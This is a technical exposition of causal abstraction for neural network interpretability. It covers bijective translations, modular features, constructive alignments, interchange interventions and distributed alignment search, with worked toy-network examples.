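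Sutter and colleagues build this condition into their definition, which requires one bijection for each layer of the network. Lorenz and Tull instead require that the translated model be acyclic, both before and after each intervention under study, and that input variables translate only into input variables. These requirements rule out the pair X + Y and X − Y but allow the pair X and X + Y if X is not an input, so acyclicity alone doesn't prevent every translation that mixes layers.

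A transformer layer in the usual sense is too large a unit for this purpose, because its attention output feeds the MLP and both feed the running sum. A translation that mixes the attention and MLP outputs at the same position combines a variable with its parent, as X + Y does. Mixing the running sums of several positions after the same layer avoids this problem, because none of them is a parent of another.

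### Modular features

In interpretability research, a feature is a part of a network's activity that may represent a concept. Geiger and colleagues want a definition that does not assume where features are. They count a set of variables as modular features if a bijective translation of the network exposes them and if the interventions on them form an intervention algebra. Neurons, perpendicular directions, and whole attention heads all fit this definition.

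The definition of modular features excludes very little, because the new variables of every bijective translation satisfy it. Hard interventions on any variables form an intervention algebra, and by Theorem 30 every bijection gives matching interventionals on the network. Even U = X + Y and W = X − Y are modular features, although fixing U can leave the model with no solution.

Suppose a hidden layer holds two bits, b₁ and b₂, and the output is 1 if both are 1. There are 24 bijections from the four possible states to pairs of bits. Apart from swapping the two new bits or exchanging 0 and 1 in either, they give three sets of variables:

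- b₁ and b₂
- b₁ and whether the bits differ
- b₂ and whether the bits differ

All three are modular, but setting b₁ to 1 has different effects in the first two. If the bits are (0, 1) and we hold b₂ fixed, setting b₁ to 1 gives (1, 1), and the output becomes 1. If we instead hold fixed whether the bits differ, the same change gives (1, 0), and the output stays at 0. Each description predicts the results of its own interventions perfectly.

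Philosophers of causation knew of this problem before it arose for neural networks. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes points out that when different but equivalent sets of variables can describe a causal system, whether an action counts as a manipulation of a variable depends on which other variables are in the set. One example in the paper is a pair of particles on a line. Suppose they are at 2 and 5. Moving only the first particle to 4 changes one variable if we describe the pair by the two positions. If we describe it by the first position and the gap between the particles, the same move changes both variables, since the gap shrinks from 3 to 1. In that description, changing only the first position means moving both particles together.

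*Green and grue causal variables* extends Spirtes' result to linear causal models in general, and examines whether the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can help select among equivalent sets of variables. The possibility of intervening helps little in a neural network, because a researcher who can compute τ and τ⁻¹ can carry out every matching interventional exactly, however contrived the variables are.

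Simplicity helps somewhat in choosing a translation, since it favours the rotated variables in the "and" network, where the translation replaces four arrows into the hidden layer with two. But τ can also compute things that the network does not. If a hidden layer only copies two input bits, τ can still define a variable for whether the bits differ, although the network has not computed this at that layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, translations of unlimited complexity can make any network fit any algorithm.

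Geiger and colleagues treat the usefulness of a particular set of modular features as an empirical hypothesis that experiments can refute, and they don't claim that every bijection is informative. The definition therefore specifies what kind of thing a feature is, but an experiment needs something more, such as a high-level algorithm whose variables the features should match.

Comparing features with an algorithm introduces a stricter standard, under which bijections do differ. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study which bijections T of the low-level state keep an abstraction constructive, meaning that each high-level variable is computed from its own block of low-level variables. In their example, each block is a single bit, X₁ or X₂, and the high-level model keeps both. Let T replace X₁ with Y₁, which is 1 if the bits differ, and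 keep X₂ as Y₂. Computing the high-level copy of X₁ now requires both Y₁ and Y₂, so the two high-level variables no longer have separate blocks. "Fix X₁ at 0" also stops being a hard intervention, because in the new variables it gives Y₁ the same mechanism as Y₂.

Their theorem identifies the bijections that preserve every constructive abstraction built on given blocks. They are exactly the bijections that change variables only within each block and then possibly move variables to new positions, with the assignment of blocks to concepts updated to match. Any other bijection breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may preserve others. For example, suppose the high-level variables are whether X₁ and X₂ differ and whether X₃ and X₄ differ. If T flips both X₁ and X₂ whenever X₃ is 1, it mixes the blocks, but X₁ and X₂ still differ in exactly the same cases.

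### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers looking for features usually restrict τ to linear maps because of the linear representation hypothesis. As Sutter and colleagues formulate it, the hypothesis holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations. Geiger and colleagues argue that if it is correct, rotations should be sufficient bijective translations for mechanistic interpretability.

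That conclusion needs an extra assumption, because a rotation can only produce variables whose directions are perpendicular. Suppose two neurons hold a and b − a. The first neuron gives a, and the sum of both gives b. The corresponding directions, (1, 0) and (1, 1), are not perpendicular, so no rotation gives one variable for a and another for b. The matrix with these directions as rows is invertible, so a more general linear bijection gives both variables.

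*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that definitions vary between papers and are sometimes inconsistent. It recommends that researchers state the model, the location in the network, the feature and the distribution of test inputs for every claim.

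*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes two ideas that are often conflated in the linear representation hypothesis. Linear representation means that the activations are a weighted sum of the features. Linear accessibility means that a linear function of the activations can recover a feature. For example, suppose a single neuron holds 10a + b, where a and b are digits. The representation is linear, but no linear function of 10a + b returns a. Rotating a single number cannot separate a and b, but the non-linear bijection from the numbers 0 to 99 to pairs of digits does.

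Trained networks can also store features non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues leave linearity out of their definition of modular features partly because other researchers found "onion" representations, whose features are not linearly accessible, in simple recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues add that a network's computations are non-linear, so there is no reason in principle to expect linear encoding.

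*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* reports that the number of features a layer can hold may grow exponentially with its number of neurons, even if every feature is linearly represented and linearly accessible. A rotation of n neurons gives exactly n new variables, so if a layer uses much of this capacity, no rotation can give each feature its own variable.

### Which methods are bijections

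Geiger and colleagues describe the common methods for finding features as ways to construct a bijective translation, but the methods fit that description to different degrees.

| Method | New variables | Is it a bijection? |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | directions along which the activations vary most | yes, if it keeps all n components |
| Linear probe | directions from which a classifier reads a concept | yes, after adding directions to fill the space |
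| Distributed alignment search | directions from a trained rotation | yes |
| Reversible network | non-linear functions of the activations | yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | many more features than neurons | only approximately |

Principal component analysis produces n perpendicular directions for n neurons. Researchers often keep only the first few, which makes the map lossy. Geiger and colleagues write the directions as the rows of a matrix P but then multiply the activations by the transpose Pᵀ, which gives the wrong coordinates. If the rows are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the activation (0.6, 0.8) lies along the first direction. Multiplying it by P gives the correct coordinates, (1, 0), but multiplying it by Pᵀ gives (−0.28, 0.96). The map with Pᵀ is still a bijection, so Theorem 30 applies, but its variables are not the principal components.

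A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a hidden vector. Its weights usually pick out only a few directions. Geiger and colleagues choose perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace, then add more until there are as many as the hidden vector has dimensions. The hidden vector's coordinates along these unit vectors are the new variables, and the first few contain all the information the probe uses. Predicting a concept from these variables does not show that the network uses them.

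Distributed alignment search trains the map by testing interventions against a high-level algorithm. Geiger and colleagues call the map a rotation, but Sutter and colleagues observe that the software uses orthogonal matrices, which also include reflections, and that allowing reflections does not make the method more powerful.

Sutter and colleagues use reversible networks, which have an exact inverse by construction, for non-linear translations. Each layer splits its input into two halves, a and b, and changes one half at a time by adding a function of the other. For example, a layer may replace a with a + b², and then b with b plus the square of the new a. Starting from a = 1 and b = 2, this gives 5 and then 27. Subtracting 5² from 27 recovers 2, and subtracting 2² from 5 then recovers 1. The layer has an inverse even though squaring, which maps 2 and −2 to the same number, does not. Stacking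 more layers, or using larger networks for the added functions, gives more complex bijections.

A sparse autoencoder consists of two trained networks. The encoder turns n activations into a much longer list of features, few of which should be active at once, and the decoder reconstructs the activations from that list, though never perfectly in practice. Geiger and colleagues therefore classify sparse autoencoders as approximate transformations. They add that the encoder and decoder would be a bijective translation if the reconstruction were perfect.

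Perfect reconstruction does not guarantee a bijective translation. Suppose the activation is a single number h, and the encoder produces two features, f₁ = max(h, 0) and f₂ = max(−h, 0). The decoder returns f₁ − f₂, which equals h for any features the encoder produces. For h = 3 the features are (3, 0). If we set f₂ to 2, the decoder maps (3, 2) to 1. Encoding 1 gives (1, 0), so f₂ is 0 again and f₁ has dropped from 3 to 1.

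The encoder never produces (3, 2), because f₁ and f₂ cannot both be positive. A bijective translation must be able to produce every combination of values of its new variables, since an intervention can set them to any combination. For a sparse autoencoder with far more features than neurons, most combinations of feature values are not the encoding of any activation, so setting one feature can change the values the encoder computes for others.

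## Merging a network into a high-level algorithm

A bijective translation can give a network better variables, but it keeps all the detail. An algorithm that a person can follow has a few variables with a few values each, so explaining a network also means discarding most of its detail. In the theory of causal abstraction, an alignment specifies what to keep.

### How an alignment fixes both maps

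An alignment divides the low-level variables into separate groups, with one non-empty group for each high-level variable and possibly some variables left over. It also gives each high-level variable a map π from the values of its group to its own values. Every high-level value must come from some group value, but π may be undefined for some group values. In the shop, the group for the total weight W is {A, B} with π(a, b) = a + b, and the group for the price Q is {P} with π(p) = p.

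The map τ on settings applies each π to its own group, so (4, 1, 7) becomes (5, 7). The map ω on interventions does the same with the fixed values, so "A = 4, B = 1" becomes "W = 5". Geiger and colleagues define ω only for hard interventions that fix whole groups, so fixing A alone or fixing a leftover variable has no translation. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the low-level one under the alignment if it is an exact transformation of it under τ and ω. The alignment determines both maps, so anyone who proposes an algorithm as an explanation of a network has to specify only the algorithm and the alignment.

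Many low-level interventions can translate to the same high-level one. For example, six ways of filling the two bags, from (0, 5) to (5, 0), all become "W = 5". Lorenz and Tull regard the opposite direction, from high level to low level, as more fundamental. The alignment assigns the group {A, B} to W, so the high-level operation "fix W" corresponds to "fix A and B", whatever the values.

This definition is more permissive than the classical one because it treats leftover variables differently. Suppose Y₃ is left over in the network that finds the larger of two numbers. On the inputs (3, 1), the hidden values are (2, 0, 4) and the output is 3. Fixing Y₃ at 10 raises the output to 6. Under Beckers and Halpern's rule, fixing a leftover variable translates to doing nothing in the high-level model, because every high-level setting remains possible. Doing nothing would then have to give both 3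 and 6, so Y₃ could not be left over. Geiger and colleagues still used that rule in their 2023 version. Under the later definition, the high-level model makes no prediction about interventions on Y₃, so Y₃ can be left out.

### Exact transformations that are not constructive

Some exact transformations cannot come from an alignment. One example is Beckers and Halpern's pair of models, where X₂ copies X₁ in M₁ but not in M₂. Suppose both variables are 1 in both models without interventions. Let τ leave settings unchanged, and let ω send "X₁ = 0" to "X₁ = 0, X₂ = 0". Under these interventions, both models end at (0, 0), and with the restricted sets of interventions described earlier, M₂ is an exact transformation of M₁. An alignment cannot produce this ω, because it would translate "X₁ = 0" to "X₁ = 0" alone, and M₂ would end at (0, 1). Pairing the variables the other way round or relabelling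 their values doesn't help, because one variable of M₁ affects the other, which never happens in M₂.

In another of their examples, the high-level model has an extra variable X*, which is a parent of all the others. When X* is 1, the other variables behave as in the low-level model, and when it is 0, they can behave in any way. The map τ copies the low-level setting and always adds X* = 1. Since nothing in the low-level model corresponds to X*, no alignment can assign it a group of low-level variables. Geiger and colleagues cite this as an exact transformation that is not constructive. But their definition of an exact transformation requires τ to reach every high-level setting, and τ never reaches one with X* = 0, so the transformation isn't exact by that definition.

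Bijective translations provide more useful cases. In the "and" network, the translated variables U₁ and U₂ each depend on both hidden neurons, so they don't correspond to separate groups of neurons, even though the translation is exact.

### Three operations

Proposition 40 in Geiger and colleagues' paper breaks every alignment into three simpler ones:

1. Remove the leftover variables.
2. Merge each remaining group into a single variable, whose value is the list of the group's values.
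3. Merge values, by replacing each list with its translation under π.

The proof only has to check that carrying out the steps in this order gives back the original alignment.

In a finite acyclic model, the first two steps always produce a working model. Substitution can safely remove the leftover variables because no intervention in the domain of ω acts on them. Merging a group is also safe because the new mechanism computes all the old ones together, and the experimenter loses only the ability to fix part of the group. Merging can create a cycle, as when A and C became one variable in the chain A → B → C, but the solutions stay the same.

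Merging values can fail. An earlier version of Geiger and colleagues' paper gives an example with two variables, X = 0 and Y = X + 2, where X can be 0 or 1. If we merge both values of X into "true", then fixing X at 0 gives Y = 2 and fixing it at 1 gives Y = 3, but both translate to "fix X at true", which can have only one result. In an acyclic model, two values can share a translation only if swapping one for the other, with everything else held fixed, never changes the translated value of another variable. Geiger and colleagues illustrate a good merge with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. A model can merge crimson and scarlet into "red" because they have the same effect on the bird.

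Abstract interpretation, a similar method in program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, runs a program on coarse descriptions of numbers, such as their signs. Geiger and colleagues describe it as the special case of constructive abstraction in which the models are acyclic and each high-level variable has a single low-level variable as its group. This description fits z = x · y, because the signs of x and y determine the sign of z, but not z = x + y, because 3 + (−2) is positive and 3 + (−5) is negative. An analysis tool would report "any sign" for the sum of a positive and a negative number, which is correct but vague. A constructive abstraction can't use "any sign" as a value, because no number translates to it. Constructive abstraction therefore covers only the analyses that lose no precision, although the description suggests that it covers all of them.

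Proposition 40 concerns alignments and does not guarantee that a causal model exists after each operation. The 2023 version contained the stronger claim that constructive abstraction holds exactly when the three operations can build the high-level model from the low-level one. This claim is true for finite acyclic models, because the first two operations always succeed and the third then succeeds exactly when constructive abstraction holds.

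Under the later definition, it fails for cyclic models. Take the earlier cyclic model X = 0, Y = Y + X, and let Y be left over. The high-level model has one variable with the single value "zero", and π translates only X = 0. With no intervention or with X fixed at 0, the low-level model's solutions are X = 0 with any Y. These all translate to "zero", so the high-level model is a constructive abstraction. But the removal step fails, because no model of X alone can match the full model when X is fixed at 1.

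### The network that computes a maximum

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the three operations on the network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. With Y₃ removed, as before, Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + x₁ + x₂). Merging Y₁ and Y₂ gives a variable with the value (y₁, y₂), which is (2, 0) on the inputs (3, 1) and (0, 2) on the inputs (1, 3). The last step is meant to reduce this pair to one bit, B, which is 1 if x₁ is at least x₂ and 0 otherwise. The final algorithm outputs x₁ if B = 1 and x₂ if B = 0.

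The printed map for the last step sets B to 1 if y₁ ≥ 0. The network never produces a negative y₁, so the map gives B = 1 on every input, including (1, 3), where the algorithm has B = 0. Setting B to 1 when y₂ = 0 instead fixes this, because y₂ is 0 exactly when x₁ ≥ x₂.

With the repaired map, the algorithm agrees with the network on every input, but not when we intervene on the hidden pair. If we run the network on (3, 1) and fix the pair at (0, 5), it outputs ½(0 + 5 + 3 + 1) = 4.5. The pair translates to B = 0, so the algorithm outputs x₂ = 1. Geiger and colleagues present the final model as a constructive abstraction of the network, but the abstraction is exact only for interventions on the inputs and the output.

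The failure also occurs with a pair that the network does produce. Fixing the pair at (0, 2), its value on the inputs (1, 3), leaves the network's output at 3, while the algorithm again outputs 1. The network adds Y₁ and Y₂ to get the distance between the inputs, then computes the maximum as half of the inputs' sum plus half of that distance. Nothing after the hidden layer uses the information about which input is larger.

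This suggests merging y₁ and y₂ into the high-level variable D = y₁ + y₂ instead, with the mechanisms D = |x₁ − x₂| and Z = ½(D + x₁ + x₂). Pairs (y₁, y₂) with the same sum have the same effect on Z, so they can be merged.

| Inputs | Hidden pair | Network | Algorithm with B | Algorithm with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (2, 0), as computed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 3) | (0, 2), as computed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
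| (3, 1) | fixed at (0, 2) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (3, 1) | fixed at (0, 5) | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

Both algorithms compute the maximum of any two positive numbers, so testing them on inputs can't distinguish them. Only intervening on the hidden variables shows that the network computes a distance instead of selecting one of the numbers.

### A hand-built network for comparing pairs

The abstraction holds for the network that compares two pairs of shapes. The algorithm has seven variables. X₁ to X₄ are the shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. Y₁ is true if X₁ = X₂, Y₂ is true if X₃ = X₄, and Z is true if Y₁ = Y₂.

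The network encodes a pentagon as (0.012, −0.301), a square as (−0.812, 0.456) and a triangle as (0.682, 0.333). If the codes of the first two shapes are (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), the first four neurons of hidden layer 1 compute

$$a_1 - b_1, \quad a_2 - b_2, \quad b_1 - a_1, \quad b_2 - a_2$$

and replace negative results with 0. For a square and a triangle this gives (0, 0.123, 1.494, 0). All four neurons are 0 exactly when the shapes are the same. Their sum, p, is the distance between the two codes, measured by adding up the differences in each coordinate. The other four neurons do the same for the last two shapes, with sum q.

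The four working neurons of hidden layer 2 hold p, q, p − q and q − p, again with 0 in place of negative numbers. The first output neuron combines them into

$$\lvert p - q\rvert - (1-\varepsilon)(p+q)$$

with 0 in place of a negative result, where ε is a small positive number. The other output neuron is always 0.

If both pairs match, p and q are 0 and so is the expression. If only one pair matches, say the first, the expression is q − (1 − ε)q = εq, which is positive. If neither matches, p and q both lie between 1.304 and 1.617, so their difference is small compared with their sum, and the expression is negative for any ε below about 0.89. With ε = 0.1:

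| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Expression | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| triangle, triangle | square, square | 0 | 0 | 0 | true |
| triangle, triangle | square, triangle | 0 | 1.617 | 0.162 | false |
| square, triangle | triangle, triangle | 1.617 | 0 | 0.162 | false |
| pentagon, triangle | square, triangle | 1.304 | 1.617 | −2.316 | true |

The network's answer is "false" if the first output is positive and "true" otherwise. Geiger and colleagues label the first output "true" and read the answer as "true" when that output exceeds the other, which gives the opposite answer on every input. A correct rule must swap the two labels and also count a tie as "true", because both outputs are 0 when the answer should be "true".

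The alignment assigns two input neurons to each shape, the first four neurons of hidden layer 1 to Y₁, the other four to Y₂, and both output neurons to Z. Removing hidden layer 2, which isn't assigned to any high-level variable, reduces the network from 26 variables to 18. Merging each group of neurons into one variable leaves seven. Merging values then replaces lists of numbers with shapes and truth values.

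Geiger and colleagues translate a hidden group's value only if the network produces it on some input, and they translate it to the truth value that the algorithm has on that input. Each group has seven such values. The list of four zeros becomes "true", and the six lists that come from two different shapes become "false".

The allowed interventions therefore set the inputs and may also fix one or both hidden groups at values copied from runs on other inputs. Copying values this way is called an interchange intervention. There are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so copying one group from another run gives 81² = 6,561 combinations of inputs, and copying each group from its own run gives 81³ = 531,441. Geiger and colleagues provide code that checks that the network and the algorithm agree on every combination.

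In one of these experiments, the network runs on (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), with the second group's values copied from a run on (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle). On its own, each run outputs "false" because exactly one pair matches. With the copied values, p is 0 because the pentagons match, and q is 0 because the triangles in the other run match, so the output becomes "true". In the algorithm, Y₁ is true and the intervention sets Y₂ to true, so Z is also true.

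For this network, we can also explain without code why every check succeeds. Each group takes only seven values, so most combinations are repeats and only 5,184 are distinct. The output depends on hidden layer 1 only through p and q, and copying a group from another run always gives that group a sum that is either 0 or between 1.304 and 1.617. The four cases in the table therefore cover every allowed intervention.

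The map must be restricted to values that the network produces. Suppose we extend it so that every list other than four zeros becomes "false", and fix the first group at (0.05, 0, 0, 0) while the second pair is a square and a triangle. With ε = 0.1, the expression is 1.567 − 0.9 × 1.667, or about 0.07, so the network outputs "false". But Y₁ and Y₂ are both false in the algorithm, so it outputs "true". The algorithm describes how the network behaves on these three shapes and on mixtures of such runs, but it can be wrong about other activations.

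### Translating first, then merging

The groups in the hand-built network are easy to find because its designers kept the two pairs in separate neurons. When Geiger and colleagues train a network of the same shape on the task, the algorithm is not visible in its weights. They report that one can still learn a rotation of a hidden vector that makes the algorithm a constructive abstraction of the translated network. The full procedure is therefore to translate the network into new variables and then merge them. Lorenz and Tull call the result a distributed causal abstraction.

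The algorithm for the "and" network has two truth values, B₁ and B₂, which copy the inputs, and it outputs true if both are true. Each hidden neuron's value determines both inputs. Y₁, for example, is 0, 0.94, 0.34 or 1.28 on the four possible inputs. Aligning Y₁ with B₁ and Y₂ with B₂ therefore gives the right translation when there are no interventions. The alignment fails under interventions, because copying Y₁ from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) leaves the network's output at 0, whereas setting B₁ to true makes the algorithm's output true.

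Rotating the hidden pair first gives U₁ and U₂, which we align with B₁ and B₂, with 1 meaning "true" and 0 meaning "false". On the inputs (1, 1), setting B₁ to false corresponds to the following interventions:

| Model | Intervention | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | set the component of the hidden vector that belongs to U₁ to 0 | Y₁ = 0.34, Y₂ = 0.94 | 0 |
| Translated network | U₁ = 0 | U₁ = 0, U₂ = 1 | 0 |
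| Algorithm | B₁ = false | B₁ = false, B₂ = true | false |

The chain is exact because exact transformations compose. Let τ₁ and ω₁ lead from M to M′, and τ₂ and ω₂ from M′ to M″. For every interventional I that both steps can translate,

$$\tau_2\big(\tau_1(\mathrm{Solve}(M_I))\big) = \tau_2\big(\mathrm{Solve}(M'_{\omega_1(I)})\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(M''_{\omega_2(\omega_1(I))}\big)$$

The left equality holds because the step from M to M′ is exact, and the right one holds because the step from M′ to M″ is exact. Rubenstein and colleagues add that applying ω₁ and then ω₂ preserves order and reaches every high-level intervention, because each map does both on its own.

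The steps can be chained only if ω₂ starts from the same kind of interventions that ω₁ produces. ω₁ produces hard interventions on the translated variables, and ω₂ is defined for those that fix whole groups at values with a translation. Fixing U₁ at 0.5 has a counterpart in the network but none in the algorithm, so the chain does not cover it.

Chaining two constructive abstractions gives another constructive abstraction. Each final variable's group is the union of the groups of the middle variables it was built from, and anything left out in either step stays left out. A translation followed by a merge is not necessarily constructive with respect to the original neurons, since B₁ and B₂ each depend on both Y₁ and Y₂.

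The order of the steps also matters. If we remove Y₂ from the "and" network before translating it, the mechanism of Z uses the inputs in place of Y₂, and Y₁ is the only neuron left in its layer. A rotation of the hidden layer can then only change the sign of Y₁, so it can no longer produce U₁ and U₂.

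## Testing an abstraction with interchange interventions

The hand-built shapes network has so few inputs that a program can try every allowed combination. A trained network usually has too many, so a researcher has to choose which interventions to try, and the theory gives no rule for choosing them. Pîslar and colleagues give the usual argument for interchange interventions, which is that the copied value comes from a run on a known input, so the algorithm already determines what that value should mean.

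An interchange intervention needs a base input, a source input and a set of non-input variables to target. We run the network on the source and record the values of the targets, then run it on the base with the targets fixed at those values. We can use several sources, each with its own targets. Many papers call this activation patching, though some use that name for any overwriting of activations.

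This way of giving activations a meaning can fail. For example, take the network that finds the larger of two numbers and the algorithm whose variable B is 1 if x₁ is at least x₂. Suppose we align B with the neuron Y₁ alone. Y₁ is 0 for both inputs (1, 3) and (2, 2), but B is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. No map from Y₁ to B can be right for both, so Geiger and colleagues conclude that the abstraction does not hold under this alignment.

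The copied value can also come from a run that already contains an intervention. Suppose we want to know how the vector R¹₁ in the two-layer transformer affects the attention output A²₃, ignoring its other effects. We record R¹₁ on the source, run the base with R¹₁ fixed at that value, and record A²₃. Then we run the base again with only A²₃ fixed at its recorded value. This is a recursive interchange intervention, better known as path patching. If there are several routes between the two variables, we also hold the variables on the unwanted routes at their base values in the second run.

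### Copying a variable that no neuron holds

A distributed interchange intervention copies a variable that exists only after a bijective translation. For example, in the "and" network with the 20-degree rotation, we can take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and copy the translated variable U₁ from the source to the base.

1. Run the source. The hidden neurons hold (0.94, −0.34).
2. Translate this pair, which gives (U₁, U₂) = (1, 0), and record U₁ = 1.
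3. Run the base up to the hidden layer. The neurons hold (0.34, 0.94), which translates to (0, 1).
4. Overwrite U₁ with the recorded value, which gives (1, 1).
5. Translate back, which gives (1.28, 0.60), and continue the base run from there. The output is 1.

Each input alone gives the output 0. The algorithm gives the same output as the network, because B₁ is true in the source, B₂ is true in the base, and the output is true if both are.

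Definition 46 in the 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues does not do this if we read it literally, because the result does not depend on the base. Under that definition, we solve the translated model with the copied values fixed, translate the solution back, and replace every variable's mechanism with the resulting constant. In the example, the inputs have the default value 0, so the solution has U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0, and the output is 0 for every base.

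Every bijective translation comes with an interventional, τ⁻¹ ∘ H ∘ τ ∘ F, which avoids the problem if H overwrites the chosen variables with their values from the source run. Since the old mechanisms F still run on the base, the variables that H does not overwrite keep their base values. The earlier definition in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) already has this form.

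### Learning the translation

For the "and" network, we knew which rotation to use. Distributed alignment search, which the 2023 paper introduced, learns it. Let N be the network, A the algorithm, b a base and s₁, …, sₖ the sources, one for each of the k high-level variables that we want to find. The search looks for the rotation that minimizes

$$\ell = \sum_{b,\,s_1,\dots,s_k} \mathrm{CE}\Big(N_{b,\;\mathrm{DII}(s_1,\dots,s_k)},\; A_{b,\;\mathrm{II}(s_1,\dots,s_k)}\Big)$$

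The first term is the network's output on b after the distributed interchange intervention (DII), and the second is the algorithm's output after the matching interchange intervention (II). CE is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the algorithm's answer. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1.

Instead of trying one group of neurons after another, as earlier methods did, the search uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation. The network and the algorithm stay fixed, so the search can't train the network to do the task. The researcher still has to choose which vector to search in and how many dimensions to give each variable, and usually tries several combinations.

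### Scoring an imperfect match

An exact transformation either holds or fails, and a single failed intervention is enough for it to fail. Geiger and colleagues therefore define approximate transformation, which gives a score:

$$\mathbb{S}_{I \sim P}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(M_I)),\; \mathrm{Solve}(M^*_{\omega(I)})\big)\Big]$$

Sim compares the total settings that the two routes produce, P is a probability distribution over interventions, and 𝕊 is a statistic, such as the average, that summarizes the results.

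The result of the test can depend on the choice of these three ingredients. In one of the paper's examples, after a small correction to the printed map, the low-level model adds two whole numbers and the high-level model adds only multiples of 10. The map τ rounds every number down to a multiple of 10. For 17 and 25, the low-level sum is 42, which rounds down to 40, but the high-level model computes 10 + 20 = 30. The error is 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits, and 0 otherwise. If all pairs are equally likely, the average error is 4.5, the largest error is 10, and the models agree 55% of the time.

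Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the special case where Sim is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise, P covers interchange interventions, and 𝕊 is the average. If every source is the same as its base, IIA only measures how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer on ordinary inputs.

An IIA needs to be compared with the score of an intervention that has no effect, because a wrong alignment can still score high. In the "and" network, for example, it is wrong to align B₁ with the neuron Y₁ without rotating. Of the 16 combinations of base and source, the algorithm outputs true in 4. The network outputs 1 in only one of those 4 and in none of the other 12, so the IIA is 13/16, or 81%. An intervention that does nothing would score 75%, because copying B₁ from another input often doesn't change the answer. With the rotation, the score is 100%.

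### What a perfect score leaves open

Even an IIA of 100% is weaker than an exact transformation, in part because IIA compares only outputs. Suppose a network copies its input into two neurons, H₁ and H₂, and outputs H₁. In the proposed algorithm, Y copies the input, W copies Y, and the output copies Y. We align Y with H₁ and W with H₂. Copying the values of Y and H₁ from another run changes both outputs in the same way, and copying those of W and H₂ changes neither, so IIA is 100%. But the algorithm's arrow from Y to W is false, because changing Y changes W, while changing H₁ leaves H₂ as it was. An exact transformation requires the complete settings to match, so this mismatch rules one out.

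The test also uses only values that the network produces on real inputs, though copying them creates some unusual states in which one part of the network holds values from a different run than the rest. The shapes network passes every interchange intervention but still disagrees with its algorithm at some activations that no input produces. Passing the test is therefore not enough to predict how a network behaves under steering or after damage.

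Researchers usually test only a sample of the possible interventions. If an algorithm is wrong on 1% of possible interventions, it takes 299 random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. This matters most for rare but serious behaviour, which a high average can hide.

### Two inputs that always agree

Testing on a restricted set of inputs can even hide which input matters. Suppose a network has two binary inputs, A and B. Its hidden neuron H copies A, its output copies H, and nothing uses B. The only allowed inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The proposed algorithm is a chain in which Y copies X and Z copies Y, with X aligned to B, Y to H, and Z to the output. The algorithm gives the right answer on both inputs, and copying H from one run to the other changes the network's output just as copying Y changes the algorithm's. IIA is 100%, although B has no effect on the network's output.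 On (1, 0), the network outputs 1 but the algorithm outputs 0.

Taking more samples or also comparing hidden values would not help. If the allowed interventions set the two inputs together, the algorithm is even an exact transformation of the network. The alignment assigns the group {A, B} to X, and its map π sends (0, 0) to 0 and (1, 1) to 1. Reading A and reading B give the same result on these two pairs, so the alignment doesn't determine whether X stands for A or B.

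The usual reason to look inside a network is to predict what it will do on new inputs, and only one reading does that correctly, so it isn't enough that both make the same predictions on the allowed inputs. Still, no test on a limited set of inputs can guarantee anything about the rest, because for any network, someone could build another that behaves identically on the tested inputs and differently on one more. Every method of explaining networks, including causal abstraction, therefore needs assumptions about inputs. This answers the complaint about generalization, but the test also misses that B is irrelevant on the two allowed inputs.

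Another reply is to include the restriction in the explanation, as in "this algorithm describes the network when A = B". Such explanations can be useful because networks often learn shortcuts that work on almost all the inputs they receive. The condition makes the predictions correct, but it doesn't show whether A or B is the cause.

Running the network on (1, 0) can resolve the ambiguity in this example. If a second hidden neuron held a copy of B and we aligned Y with that neuron, an interchange intervention would also reveal the mistake, since replacing the neuron's value would leave the output unchanged. The ambiguity remains when two properties always occur together in the inputs and the researcher can't vary them separately.

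### The first experiments with distributed alignment search

In 2023, Geiger and colleagues trained three-layer feed-forward networks to compare two pairs of objects, the same task as the hand-built shapes network. The objects were random vectors, and the networks reached 100% accuracy, even on vectors that were not in the training data. The researchers then tested three algorithms. The first computes whether each pair matches, as the hand-built network does. The second computes this only for the left pair, and the third only stores which object comes first. All three give the right answer on every input, so only interventions can distinguish them.

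They trained the rotation on 640,000 examples and compared it with two ways of using whole neurons: a search over windows of neighbouring neurons, and the assignment of neurons closest to the learned rotation. These are the IIA scores for the first hidden layer, with half the layer's dimensions for each variable:

| Algorithm | Rotation, 16 neurons | Rotation, 32 neurons | Search over windows | Closest whole neurons |
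|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs | 100% | 99% | 60% | 73% |
| Left pair only | 90% | 99% | 64% | 60% |
| First object | 52% | 49% | 50% | 46% |

In the smaller network, two dimensions per variable were enough to score 97%. By the third layer, the scores for all three algorithms had fallen to around 50%, which is what an intervention with no effect would score if the copied variable differs from the base half the time. By then, the network has presumably combined the two comparisons into its answer. For the first algorithm, the search over windows did worse than the closest whole neurons, so it had not found the best assignment of neurons.

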